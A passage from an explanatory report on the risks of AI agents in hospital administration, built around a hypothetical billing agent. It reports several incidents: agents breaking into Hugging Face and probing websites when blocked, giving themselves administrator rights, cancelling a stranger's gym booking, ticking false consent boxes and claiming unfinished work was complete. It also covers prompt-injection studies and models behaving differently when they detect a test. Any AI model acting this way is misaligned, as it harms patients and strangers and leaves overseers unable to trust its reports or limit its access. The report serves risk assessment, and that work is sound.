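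Reviewers rated GPT-6 Astra, the stronger of the two models tested, clinically safe 99% of the time across 325 tasks, according to Pennic. Physicians rated it "very helpful" or "extremely helpful" in 93% of 646 assessments.

These are strong results for difficult work. If the 99% refers to whole tasks, though, about three of the 325 had unsafe results. At a 1% failure rate, a hospital that gave the agent 1,000 similar messages a day would get about ten unsafe results and would rely on clinicians to notice them.

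The safety score also covers only part of what a hospital needs to know. It comes from simulated inbox tasks, while the partners are working on authorization requests and referrals in real organisations. "Clinically safe" concerns the effect on the patient, so an agent could meet that standard by drafting correct ibuprofen instructions even if it had opened a record without permission. OpenAI says hospitals can require approvals, limit the agents' access and keep audit logs, but how well these controls work depends on how each hospital sets them up.

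Insurers have been automating their side of prior authorization too. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a 2025 report by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states and found that 84% used AI or machine learning. Among companies selling individual major medical insurance, 68% were using it or exploring its use for approving prior authorization requests. Companies that were only exploring its use may have done very little, and machine learning includes much older technology than agents.

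The insurer Cigna works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic to use their language models, and with the start-up Sierra on customer service agents, according to Fortune (2026). A hospital's agent may soon be sending requests to the insurer's agent, with both using models from the same developer.

In a 2025 American Medical Association survey, 61% of doctors worried that AI would increase denials of treatment they considered necessary (Undark, 2026). The association wants insurers to give detailed clinical reasons for each denial and to be more open about their algorithms. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that some states have consumer protections covering AI in these two areas, but that the Trump administration has proposed federal rules that could override many state AI laws.

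### Do these tools save time and money?

Copying information from one screen to another is tedious, takes staff away from patients and can delay a scan that everyone agrees is necessary. AI agents could take over some of this work at hospitals that are short of staff, and leave clinicians with fewer forms to complete at the end of the day. Insurers could use AI to quickly approve requests that clearly meet the rules, as Undark suggests, leaving people more time for the difficult ones.

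There is less evidence about how much of this has happened. Aetna's 20% reduction is the company's own figure. Executives in the Eliciting Insights survey reported better returns on their AI spending, but they had chosen to buy the tools. AdventHealth, a Florida-based hospital group, uses ChatGPT for Healthcare to help physician advisers with utilization management, which means checking whether care meets the criteria for coverage. OpenAI calls this one of the group's "earliest and most measurable" uses, but the physicians work with the tool rather than handing the task to an agent. None of these results measures whether patients get treated sooner or staff are less burned out.

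The most useful independent assessment is *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that evaluates health technology. It concludes that AI is likely to reduce the manual work of requesting authorizations and submitting claims, while increasing the cost of health care. Software that reads every line of a doctor's notes can find more to charge for, or support a code that pays more, which PHTI calls an increase in "billing intensity". The hospital spends less on clerks and earns more per patient, and the insurer pays the higher bills.

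Reuters reported in September 2026 that Blue Cross insurers, part of a large US federation of health insurance companies, have attributed nearly $1 billion in extra costs to AI tools. That is less than 0.02% of annual US health spending, though the comparison somewhat understates the problem because Blue Cross companies cover only part of the population. Still, the small share fits Wachter's description of the billing contest as a sideshow.

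The insurers are also a party to the dispute. A hospital could reply that its staff used to leave out diagnoses and treatments they were entitled to bill for, and that AI has made the claims more accurate. A rise in the total bill could reflect either more accurate billing or inflated billing, so someone would have to compare the codes with the patients' records to see whether the care described took place.

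PHTI reports that some insurers are "downcoding" across the board, paying claims at a lower rate than the submitted code would normally earn. This could penalise hospitals that bill carefully as well as those that exaggerate, and it gives both a reason to buy better billing software. PHTI thinks that changing how insurers pay for care would reduce costs more than any improvement in the tools.

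## How similar are hospital agents to the one that broke in?

KFF's remark that hospitals already use "these same kinds of AI systems" is true in a broad sense, since the company whose agent entered the Medicare portal also sells agents that fill in insurers' forms. But a hospital needs to know whether its own agent might respond to an obstacle in the same way. The argument that it might has four steps:

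1. The Medicare agent had an ordinary research task, and nobody asked it to hack anything.
2. Hospital agents run on related models.
3. The agent carried on after each refusal because of how developers train these models, and not only because of the test conditions.
4. A hospital agent that meets a refusal may therefore exceed its permission too.

Some hospital agents clearly run on models related to the one that entered the portal. OpenAI trained that experimental model and used GPT-6 Astra in its tests of hospital inbox work. The conclusion also depends on the claim about persistence, which is much harder to settle.

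### The two agents side by side

The hospital column below describes an agent like the ones OpenAI released in November. Other products will differ.

| | The Medicare agent | A hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Experimental, not meant for release | A released model |
| Safeguards | Fewer than in OpenAI's public products | The product's own, plus any the hospital adds |
| Task | Find a spending figure, wherever it might be | Repeat a narrow task, such as requesting an authorization |
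| Internet access | Could reach public websites | May need only hospital systems and insurers' portals |
| Starting credentials | No account or password for the portal | A working login to records, calendars or billing |
| Monitoring | Nobody noticed the intrusion for 54 days | Audit logs are available, but someone has to check them |

Most of these differences are reassuring, but the hospital agent's login is a concern. OpenAI's agent had to find a flaw before it could read anything the public couldn't see. A hospital agent with a clerk's login could open the wrong patient's record without exploiting a flaw, and the log would show a valid user opening a record. Hospitals therefore have more reason to worry about their own agents misusing the access they were given than about those agents breaking in.

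A narrow task may also give less protection than it seems to, because paperwork is full of small obstacles. Suppose an insurer's form requires the date of the patient's last physiotherapy session, and the record doesn't include it. The agent could stop and ask a staff member, but it could also search records it has no reason to open or make up a plausible date.

### Hacking attempts during ordinary research

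Other agents have tried to hack websites while looking up facts. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined public records from a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Agents were using the service as a go-between to reach pages they had trouble opening directly. In March, for example, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried a direct request, then a site that extracts the text of web pages. When both failed, it put a small program of its own inside a web address.

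The researchers, writing for the non-profit Transluce, found three hacking attempts in May and June against the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They linked the last two to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described how AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site in a single day. The agents were apparently trying to answer a public benchmark question about school counsellors and bullying. One request included the condition "1=1", which is always true. On a badly built website, this can make the database ignore its filters and return everything, but it failed here.

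Cable and colleagues found no sign that any of these attempts succeeded, but they could see only the traffic that passed through public services. The tasks are more relevant to hospitals than the results, because looking up a number on a website is much closer to clerical work than a hacking exercise is. The agents still turned to hacking when simpler methods failed.

Models other than OpenAI's have also tried to get past websites' protections. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) traced a group of agents on Tencent's cloud platform that worked around a map service's protections to answer everyday questions about places in China. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists benchmark runs in which models including GLM 5.2 and Grok 4.5 tried to get past registration and bot checks, though it does not establish that any succeeded. Anyone can download and run GLM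 5.2, an open-weight model, so this behaviour is not confined to unreleased prototypes.

### Does the persistence come from the model?

Experts disagreed about this in July, when the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) collected comments on the break-in at Hugging Face. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland argued that the core problem is how companies train their models, and that stronger containment treats only a symptom. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that a system may behave very differently with other tools, access, time or safeguards. If Noetel is right, the problem comes with the model a hospital buys, whereas on Johnson's view the agent's behaviour depends much more on how the hospital sets it up.

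OpenAI's investigation of the break-in supports both of them. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. They escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material that would help them pass. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.

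A hacking test is a poor model of hospital work, but OpenAI also found problems in two more ordinary training tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach because it had no internet access. It kept looking for a solution and eventually tried and failed to make another program on the network fetch material from outside. In the other task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time.

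Training rewarded the agent for getting the time right, which can make a model more likely to try similar methods later. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Because the tasks were mundane, this increase is the best evidence that the persistence comes partly from the model.

But the test conditions also mattered a great deal. OpenAI let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the message board. The agents also influenced one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on the board and that 700 of them later joined the attack. Some agents read the messages and declined to take part.

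The agents also lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In a later experiment, the company ran ExploitGym with a product's standing instructions and surrounding software, and found that attempts to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for hospitals, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and the ratio alone doesn't show how often attempts still happen. A hundredfold fall could be from 20% to 0.2% or from 1% to 0.01%, and the difference would matter to a hospital running thousands of tasks a day.

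A hospital that buys a finished product should get safeguards of this kind. A hospital or start-up that builds its own agent directly on the model may have to write the instructions and add the checks itself. So two hospitals could use the same model and face quite different risks.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the Hugging Face attack, was already available to the public (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*). It played a smaller part than the internal model and ran with reduced safeguards. So releasing a model does not remove the behaviour, but we can't tell from the attack how often Sol would do something similar when customers use it.

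In August, after two more incidents at outside testing organisations, OpenAI (2026) said that tests with lowered safeguards did not show how models normally behave in public products. The company has an interest in making this claim, but its experiment with product safeguards supports it.

### What Anthropic's incidents add

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests, with the usual cyber safeguards turned off. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet.

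This is weaker evidence about hospitals than the spreadsheet task, because attacking a target that the instructions call simulated is a different mistake from ignoring a real website's refusal. A hospital agent would have no such reason to treat an insurer's portal as part of an exercise.

A fifth case is harder to explain by a configuration mistake, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This test also involved a hacking task with the safeguards off.

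Anthropic nevertheless treated the incidents as relevant to the models it sells. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a safety report published at release, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

### When the agent already has an account

The gym-booking case in Australia resembles hospital scheduling more closely than any of these tests. In August, a man asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class that had sold out. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the assistant found a flaw that let it book classes months beyond the normal limit. The man then asked it to move him up a waiting list. It found that the system didn't stop users from cancelling each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger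 from the list.

The man was using the assistant outside a laboratory, with no message board or impossible hacking puzzle involved, and a hospital scheduler might hear a request like his every day. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) adds that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The agency calls this "specification gaming", which means achieving the stated goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intent.

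The gym's system was missing a check, but a hospital scheduler's login may be designed to let the user cancel any patient's appointment, because moving appointments is part of the job. An agent with that login could remove a patient from a clinic list without exploiting a flaw. Only its instructions, or an extra limit on the account, would keep it to acceptable cancellations.

OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) raises a similar concern. In July, several developers said that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without authorisation. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it deserves less weight than a technical investigation. If the reports are accurate, a released model caused serious damage through access its users had given it.

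These two cases make the fourth step of the argument more believable than the Medicare breach does alone. Neither shows how often such things happen.

### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

Suppose a newspaper finds ten cases in which agents exceeded their permission. That would be 1% of tasks if agents carried out 1,000 in that period, but one in a million if they carried out ten million. The newspaper's list would be the same either way, and it would leave out any cases nobody noticed.

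Most of the alarming numbers can't be used to calculate a rate of misconduct. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI agents had accessed data, most of it public, from 55 targeted websites, including the Mayo Clinic's. That shows the activity was widespread, but to get a rate we would also need to know how many research tasks the agents completed without doing anything improper.

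A few sources do give both numbers:

| Event | Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 acts outside the scope of AISI's test | 9 | 43 runs | 21% |
| Intrusions in Anthropic's first search | 3 | About 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests | 1 in 47,000 |
| Intrusions in Anthropic's widest search | 4 | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |
| Moderate-severity alerts on OpenAI's internal coding agents | About 1,000 | Tens of millions of runs | Below 1 in 10,000 |

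Both Anthropic shares count each intrusion as one transcript. Three of the four intrusions are the same, but the shares differ by a factor of more than 2,000 because the company added hundreds of millions of transcripts to the search, many from work unrelated to hacking. The smaller share is good evidence that Anthropic has few undiscovered intrusions of this severity, but it provides little evidence about what an agent does when it is denied access.

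AISI's 21% has the opposite problem, because every run was a hacking challenge with the safeguards off. It also comes from only 43 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

OpenAI's coding agents are the most similar to a hospital's because they do everyday work for employees. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored them for five months and that no real conversation triggered the most severe alert. Many of the moderate alerts came from staff deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the true rate looks even lower. However, the alerts cover only behaviour the monitor recognised. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but both the monitor and the employees could miss an agent's mistake.

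Developers also test models before releasing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and avoiding misaligned behaviour in "realistic work environments". These are much more useful to a hospital than general scores for medical knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as a computer-use agent, but its summary concentrates on malicious requests and prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in material it reads. The man at the gym made no malicious request, and nobody is known to have planted instructions for his assistant, so a model could do well on both measures and still remove a stranger from a waiting list.

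Even a well-chosen test may give the wrong rate of bad behaviour if the model recognises it as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test were linked to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models behave better when they detect a test, the measured rates will be lower than the rates in real work.

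### How far the comparison holds

Hospital agents resemble the Medicare agent most closely when something blocks an ordinary task. Developers train both to keep working towards a goal, and the spreadsheet and gym cases show that this can lead to unauthorised actions even without hostile instructions. KFF's comparison is fair to that extent, but it would be misleading if it suggested that hospital agents are likely to attack government servers. A released model inside a properly configured product has more safeguards and usually much less reason to look for unauthorised access.

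None of these incidents involved an agent that a hospital was using, so the size of the risk in hospitals is still a guess. Better evidence would start with how many tasks hospital agents attempt and how often they meet a refusal, a missing document or a broken page. Blocked tasks should be counted separately because the overall rate can hide a higher rate after an obstacle. If an agent handled 10,000 requests, met obstacles in 500 and exceeded its permission in five of those, it would have done so in 0.05% of all requests but 1% of the blocked ones.

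Someone would then have to compare the agent's actions, including those the software permitted, with what the hospital had allowed. A search for failed logins would miss an agent that used a valid account to open the wrong record. Hospitals would also need the same figures for human clerks, who sometimes look at records they shouldn't, to judge whether an agent makes things better or worse.

A small trial could easily make an agent look safer than it is. If a hospital checked 1,000 blocked tasks and found no unauthorised action, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI's partners are still testing its health care agents, so they could collect these numbers before the agents are in routine use.

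## What can go wrong when a hospital gives an agent access?

An agent that chases unpaid bills has to read patients' records, change claims and write to insurers. Many health organisations also let agents work under a clinician's identity. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 35% of organisations in the Imprivata survey did this across clinical workflows, and another 46% combined it with separate accounts for agents. A doctor's login may open thousands of records because nobody can predict which patient the doctor will see next, but an agent handling one claim needs only one record.

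Harm can then arise in four ways:

- The agent exceeds its task.
- The agent carries on with its task after the reason for it has gone.
- An outsider steers the agent by prompt injection.
- The agent makes an ordinary mistake, and linked systems spread it.

In an invented example, a hospital gives an infusion to a woman with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, and bills her insurer $6,000. The insurer refuses to pay because it has seen no evidence that she tried a cheaper medicine first. The hospital tells its billing agent to get the claim paid and gives it access to health records, the claims system and email. The woman's next infusion is in three weeks.

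### The agent exceeds its task

The billing agent looks through the bowel clinic's notes and finds nothing about the cheaper medicine. It then searches the rest of the patient's record, including her psychiatrist's notes, and emails the whole file to the insurer, when it could have reported the gap to a clerk and stopped. This harms her privacy whether or not the insurer pays. The agent might also tick a box on the appeal form certifying that she took the cheaper medicine. The hospital would then receive money because of a false statement, and might have to pay it back.

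Agents behaved in similar ways in the most relevant experiment so far, *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026). It used 47 simulated cases based on real ones in which patient advocates had helped people get care. An agent had to contact simulated insurers, clinics and suppliers to get what the patient needed. The software checked each action as the agent took it, including whether the agent had the permission and evidence it needed.

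The researchers ran 14 models three times on each case, for a total of 1,974 runs. Agents achieved everything the case required in 921 runs, but in 254 of those (28%) they broke at least one rule. The most common problem was a missing permission, usually the patient's consent. Across all runs, the software recorded 584 exchanges of patient information without consent.

In one case, a man wanted a mobility scooter through Ohio's Medicaid programme. Claude Opus 5 asked him for permission to contact his primary care office, and he agreed. The agent then ticked a box stating that he had reviewed when this permission would end and how to withdraw it, though it had discussed neither with him. Later it booked an assessment at a wheelchair clinic without his authorisation. It gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and cited his consent for the primary care office. The agent ticked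 the box falsely in all 16 runs where the patient got everything the case required.

Runs that broke rules were longer than those that didn't, averaging 80 steps against 56, so the agents don't seem to have been taking shortcuts. Rule-breaking was also more common in difficult cases, affecting 11% of successful runs on the easiest cases and 45% on the hardest. Written guidance seems to have helped only a little. Agents that opened a guide to consent had a permission failure in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for those that didn't.

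These rates may not apply to hospital billing. US privacy law generally lets a hospital send an insurer the information it needs for payment without asking the patient, so a billing agent would meet fewer consent rules than an advocate does. All the cases also came from one advocacy platform. Nobody has graded human advocates in the same way, and they may also tick boxes they shouldn't.

The differences between models are still useful to a hospital choosing one, but it would need to compare how often they break rules as well as how many cases they complete. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of its successful runs. GPT-5.6 Terra completed only 53.9%, but broke a rule in 14% of its successful runs.

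### The agent carries on after the reason has gone

An agent can cause harm by following out-of-date instructions exactly. Suppose a clerk settles the infusion claim by phone, but nobody closes the billing agent's task. The agent keeps appealing, and the insurer pays twice. Every Monday, the agent also emails a progress report, including the woman's diagnosis, to a billing consultant whose contract ended in March.

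Something like this happened at the Ontario hospital where an Otter agent transcribed a physicians' meeting. The fullest account is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital that sets out what the hospital had reported.

A physician left the hospital in June 2023. Against hospital policy, he had been using his personal email address to receive invitations to hepatology rounds, regular meetings about patients with liver disease. The organiser did not take him off the list when he left. Scassa explains in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that closing his hospital email account therefore did not stop the invitations.

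In September 2024, the physician installed Otter's tool on his own device and gave it access to his calendar, which still contained the link to the rounds. On 23 September the tool joined the online meeting without him and recorded it without notice. The physicians discussed seven patients who were in the hospital at the time. The transcript included the patients' names, diagnoses, treatment and medical notes.

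The tool then automatically emailed a summary, with access to the transcript, to the 65 people on the invitation, which is how the hospital found out. It cancelled the tool's invitation and told everyone to delete the email. Fifty-three of the 65 confirmed that they had deleted it or had never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

The hospital also told the physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he did not respond. When the commissioner's office wrote to the hospital in October 2025, 13 months after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that the company had deleted it. The office told the hospital to ask Otter directly.

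The hospital reported the breach to the commissioner on 17 December 2024, almost three months after the meeting, and wrote to five of the patients the same day. The other two had died. It sent one patient's letter to an estate trustee. It found no trustee for the other, so it placed that letter in the patient's electronic record.

Nobody hacked anything, and the tool had no rogue goal. The invitation was genuine, and the tool used a calendar that its owner had chosen to share. Its purpose was to take notes at the meetings in that calendar and send them round. Brinsa writes that "the reason for any of it to exist" had expired.

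The tool was also much less capable than OpenAI's Medicare agent. It could do little more than join a meeting, transcribe it and send an email, but that was enough to disclose seven people's medical details, and a better model would have disclosed them too.

The hospital had not approved Otter, and the tool belonged to an employee who had left 15 months earlier, so a search of current staff's devices would not have found it. The hospital has since blocked such tools on its premises, but that probably would not have stopped one on a former employee's device elsewhere.

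### An outsider steers the agent

The billing agent has to read messages from insurers. In the invented example, an outsider sends an email that looks like a reply about the claim but includes an instruction to send the woman's record to another address. The agent should treat the email as information, but it might follow the instruction instead. The outsider would not need a password, because the agent can already open the record and send email. The main harm would be to privacy, though an instruction to change payment details could also cost the hospital money.

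*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, a user types the harmful instruction. The review gives the example of a prompt that gets a badly secured system to list every patient with HIV. In an indirect injection, the instruction reaches the model through other material, such as the email above.

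The most alarming results come from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), which simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers added harmful instructions to the patient's messages, in some cases with invented medical evidence. The models gave unsafe or inappropriate recommendations in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with four of 108 without the added instructions.

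Lee and colleagues then tested three leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on one dangerous scenario. In 14 of 15 attempts, the model recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

This study shows that planted text could defeat medical safeguards, but it did not test agents. The models gave advice and had no access to health records or prescribing systems. The test on leading models also assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser had altered the message on its way to the model. An attacker who can do that can already do a lot of harm in other ways. All six models are now more than a year old.

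A public competition produced much lower rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models working as agents, and 8,648 of them, or about 3%, succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and also met conditions for concealing it.

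The two sets of results are compatible. Lee and colleagues repeated a small number of prepared attacks, while the competition's results include every attempt, even those by people still working out what to do. The competition is closer to a hospital agent's situation because its agents could use tools. However, it did not focus on health care, and participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually couldn't.

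Even a low success rate leaves some risk because an attacker can try again. If 200 independent attempts each had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63%. Real attempts would not be independent, since an agent that ignores one email will probably ignore a similar one. Hospital staff might also notice the failed attempts.

Buying a newer model may not make an agent harder to manipulate. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that a later model was better at clinical workflows but easier to manipulate while doing them. In those tests, manipulating the agent with direct instructions generally worked better than with planted ones, which is mildly reassuring for an agent that mostly reads other people's documents.

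According to Bettelheim, experts warn that an outsider could take over a physician's AI agent and use it to search across clinical systems for sensitive information. The article gives no example of this happening at a real hospital.

### Ordinary mistakes that spread

In the example of the infusion claim, the billing agent misreads a note that the woman has stopped taking steroids as saying that she has stopped the infusions. It enters an end date for the treatment in the claims system. The other systems then work correctly with this wrong information. The claims system updates her health record, and the scheduling software cancels her next infusion because the record no longer shows a need for it.

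Several recent experiments measured how often agents complete work like this without a mistake. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated health records, insurers' portals and a fax system. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) gave agents longer jobs on both the hospital's and the insurer's side, with a handbook of 1,290 documents to consult. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) used clinical tasks based on real consultations, such as choosing and ordering a medicine.

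| Experiment | Work | Size | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | Authorizations, denied claims and equipment orders | 135 tasks, 7 agent set-ups | 36.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Authorizations, insurers' reviews and care management | 75 tasks, 30 agent set-ups | 28.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Physicians' tasks in health records | 100 tasks, 12 models | 46.3%, GPT-5.5 |
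| Vasudevan and colleagues | Patient advocacy | 47 cases, 14 models | 52.5%, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 |

These tests are strict because an agent that gets almost every step right still fails the task. In Bedi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 got 82.8% of steps right but completed only 26.7% of tasks, which averaged about 13 steps each. If mistakes fell at random, an agent with that accuracy would complete only about 9% of 13-step tasks (0.828^13). The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster in certain tasks. The best agent completed 25% of the tasks involving appeals and denied claims, which is the kind of work the billing agent does.

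The type of mistake matters as much as the number. Bedi and colleagues saw agents avoid downloading and uploading files, forget information from earlier screens and fail to go back for something they had missed. The billing agent might therefore send its appeal without the document that would have persuaded the insurer. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, as in much real paperwork, an agent could not change a step after submitting it. When Chen and colleagues had agents handle authorization requests from start to finish on both the hospital's and the insurer's side, the best agents' success rate fell to zero.

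Liu and colleagues describe a mistake that could be particularly dangerous. Agents sometimes wrote the correct action in a patient's note but never placed the order. A doctor reading the note might think the patient was already getting a medicine nobody had ordered.

An agent's own report may not reveal the problem. In Vasudevan and colleagues' experiment, agents clearly claimed in 717 final summaries that the work was complete, but 233 of those summaries (32%) came from runs that had not achieved everything required. A clerk who relied on these summaries would have closed unfinished cases.

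Medical skill doesn't guarantee safe actions either. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tested 16 models with simulated patients and counted holding back for safety as a possible correct outcome. Leading models that were good at diagnosis still broke safety limits in more than half of the high-risk cases.

None of these figures should be treated as the failure rate of a hospital's agent today. Most of the models in the spring tests have since been replaced. According to Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), Anthropic reported in June that two newer models scored 51.9% on its own version of Bedi and colleagues' test, though the company says the score is not directly comparable with the original results. OpenAI's more recent inbox tests had much better results, but they used different tasks and a different measure.

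How a hospital sets up an agent can matter more than which model it uses. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a safe route through each case, one model's success rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and the other's from 44.0% to 97.2%. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a similar improvement on MedAgentBench, an older test of mostly simple health-record tasks. The best model originally completed about 70% of the tasks, but researchers later got GPT-4.1 to 91%, and to 98% after adding a memory.

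A billing agent that follows the same written steps for each claim should therefore do much better than the table suggests. But the steps don't fit the difficult claims, and a hospital may have bought the agent partly to handle those.

### When a paperwork error reaches the patient

Administrative work determines when, and sometimes whether, a patient gets treated. If the woman with Crohn's disease misses her infusion because of a mistake in a claim, her symptoms may return before anyone finds the mistake. An agent could also leave a document out of an authorization request, causing the insurer to refuse a scan, and then mark the request as finished. The patient would wait for a call while the clinic assumed the insurer was still deciding.

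The harm from a scheduling mistake depends on information the agent may not have. Moving a routine check-up by three weeks is usually harmless, but the same delay could be serious for someone with a suspicious lump. Brinsa cites Imprivata's example of an agent that moves an appointment without accounting for why it was urgent. The reason may be in a referral letter the scheduling agent can't open, so limiting an agent's access to protect privacy can make this mistake more likely.

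Both of these are projected harms. *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026), the press release for Chen and colleagues' test, adds another projection by warning that one missed policy check can lead to a refused authorization or delayed treatment. The company behind the test, actAVA.ai, had an interest in making its results sound important, but the warning is plausible because human clerks' mistakes can have the same effects.

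Some evidence suggests that administrative AI has already kept people from care. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) reports complaints from patients in the United Kingdom that an AI receptionist could not understand them, which led some to skip seeing a doctor. The complaints don't establish how many patients gave up or whether anyone became more ill as a result. But they suggest that an AI receptionist can keep people from care simply by handling calls badly, even if it stays within its task and no one attacks it.

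The Ontario disclosure is better documented, and it harmed privacy rather than treatment. The consent violations, missing orders and thalidomide recommendations happened in simulations.

Few injuries have been confirmed, but that is only modestly reassuring because hospitals have had few places to report them. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, extended its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026). To report an AI error, staff also have to recognise that an AI system was involved. If an agent cancels an infusion using a nurse's login, the record may show only that the nurse cancelled it.

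## Which guardrails can a hospital put on its own agents?

A hospital can limit what an agent can open and change, have staff approve its riskiest actions, and keep records detailed enough to find out what it did. These guardrails work fairly well against an agent that strays from its task or follows an outsider's instruction. They work less well against ordinary mistakes, because an agent that misreads a note can cause harm while staying within its permissions.

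The table applies seven guardrails to the invented billing agent, which had to get an insurer to pay for a woman's infusion.

| Guardrail | Exceeds its task | Carries on too long | Outsider steers it | Mistake spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of agents | Misses | Makes visible | Misses | Misses |
| Separate identity | Makes visible | Makes visible | Makes visible | Makes visible |
| Least privilege with expiring credentials | Stops the search of psychiatric notes; misses the false statement | Stops when access expires | Stops the email to a strange address | Stops only if the agent can't edit treatment dates |
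| Human approval | Stops if the reviewer checks the record | Misses unless the reviewer knows the claim is settled | Stops if the reviewer notices the address | Stops if changes to treatment dates need approval |
| Staged autonomy | Makes visible during the trial | Mostly misses | Mostly misses | Makes common mistakes visible during the trial |
| Independent logs | Makes visible | Makes visible | Makes visible | Makes visible if someone rereads the note |
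| Shut-off | Stops further harm once noticed | Stops further harm once noticed | Stops further harm once noticed | Stops further mistakes, but not the spread of earlier ones |

### A register and a separate identity

A register is a list of every agent in use. The billing agent's entry would give its purpose, the systems it can use, the employee responsible for it and the date when its task ends or comes up for renewal. If somebody reads the list, the end date could help them notice the weekly emails going to a consultant who no longer works for the hospital. But the entry would stay the same even if the agent searched psychiatric notes every day.

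A register can also control access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running and denying access to any unregistered agent. This would not stop a tool that never logs in to the hospital's systems, such as the Otter agent in Ontario, which joined through a meeting link.

Some hospitals ban categories of agent. UCLA Health's *Note on Agentic AI Tools* tells staff not to use OpenClaw and similar agents, which operate a person's computer with broad access to their data and accounts. It directs staff to a list of approved tools.

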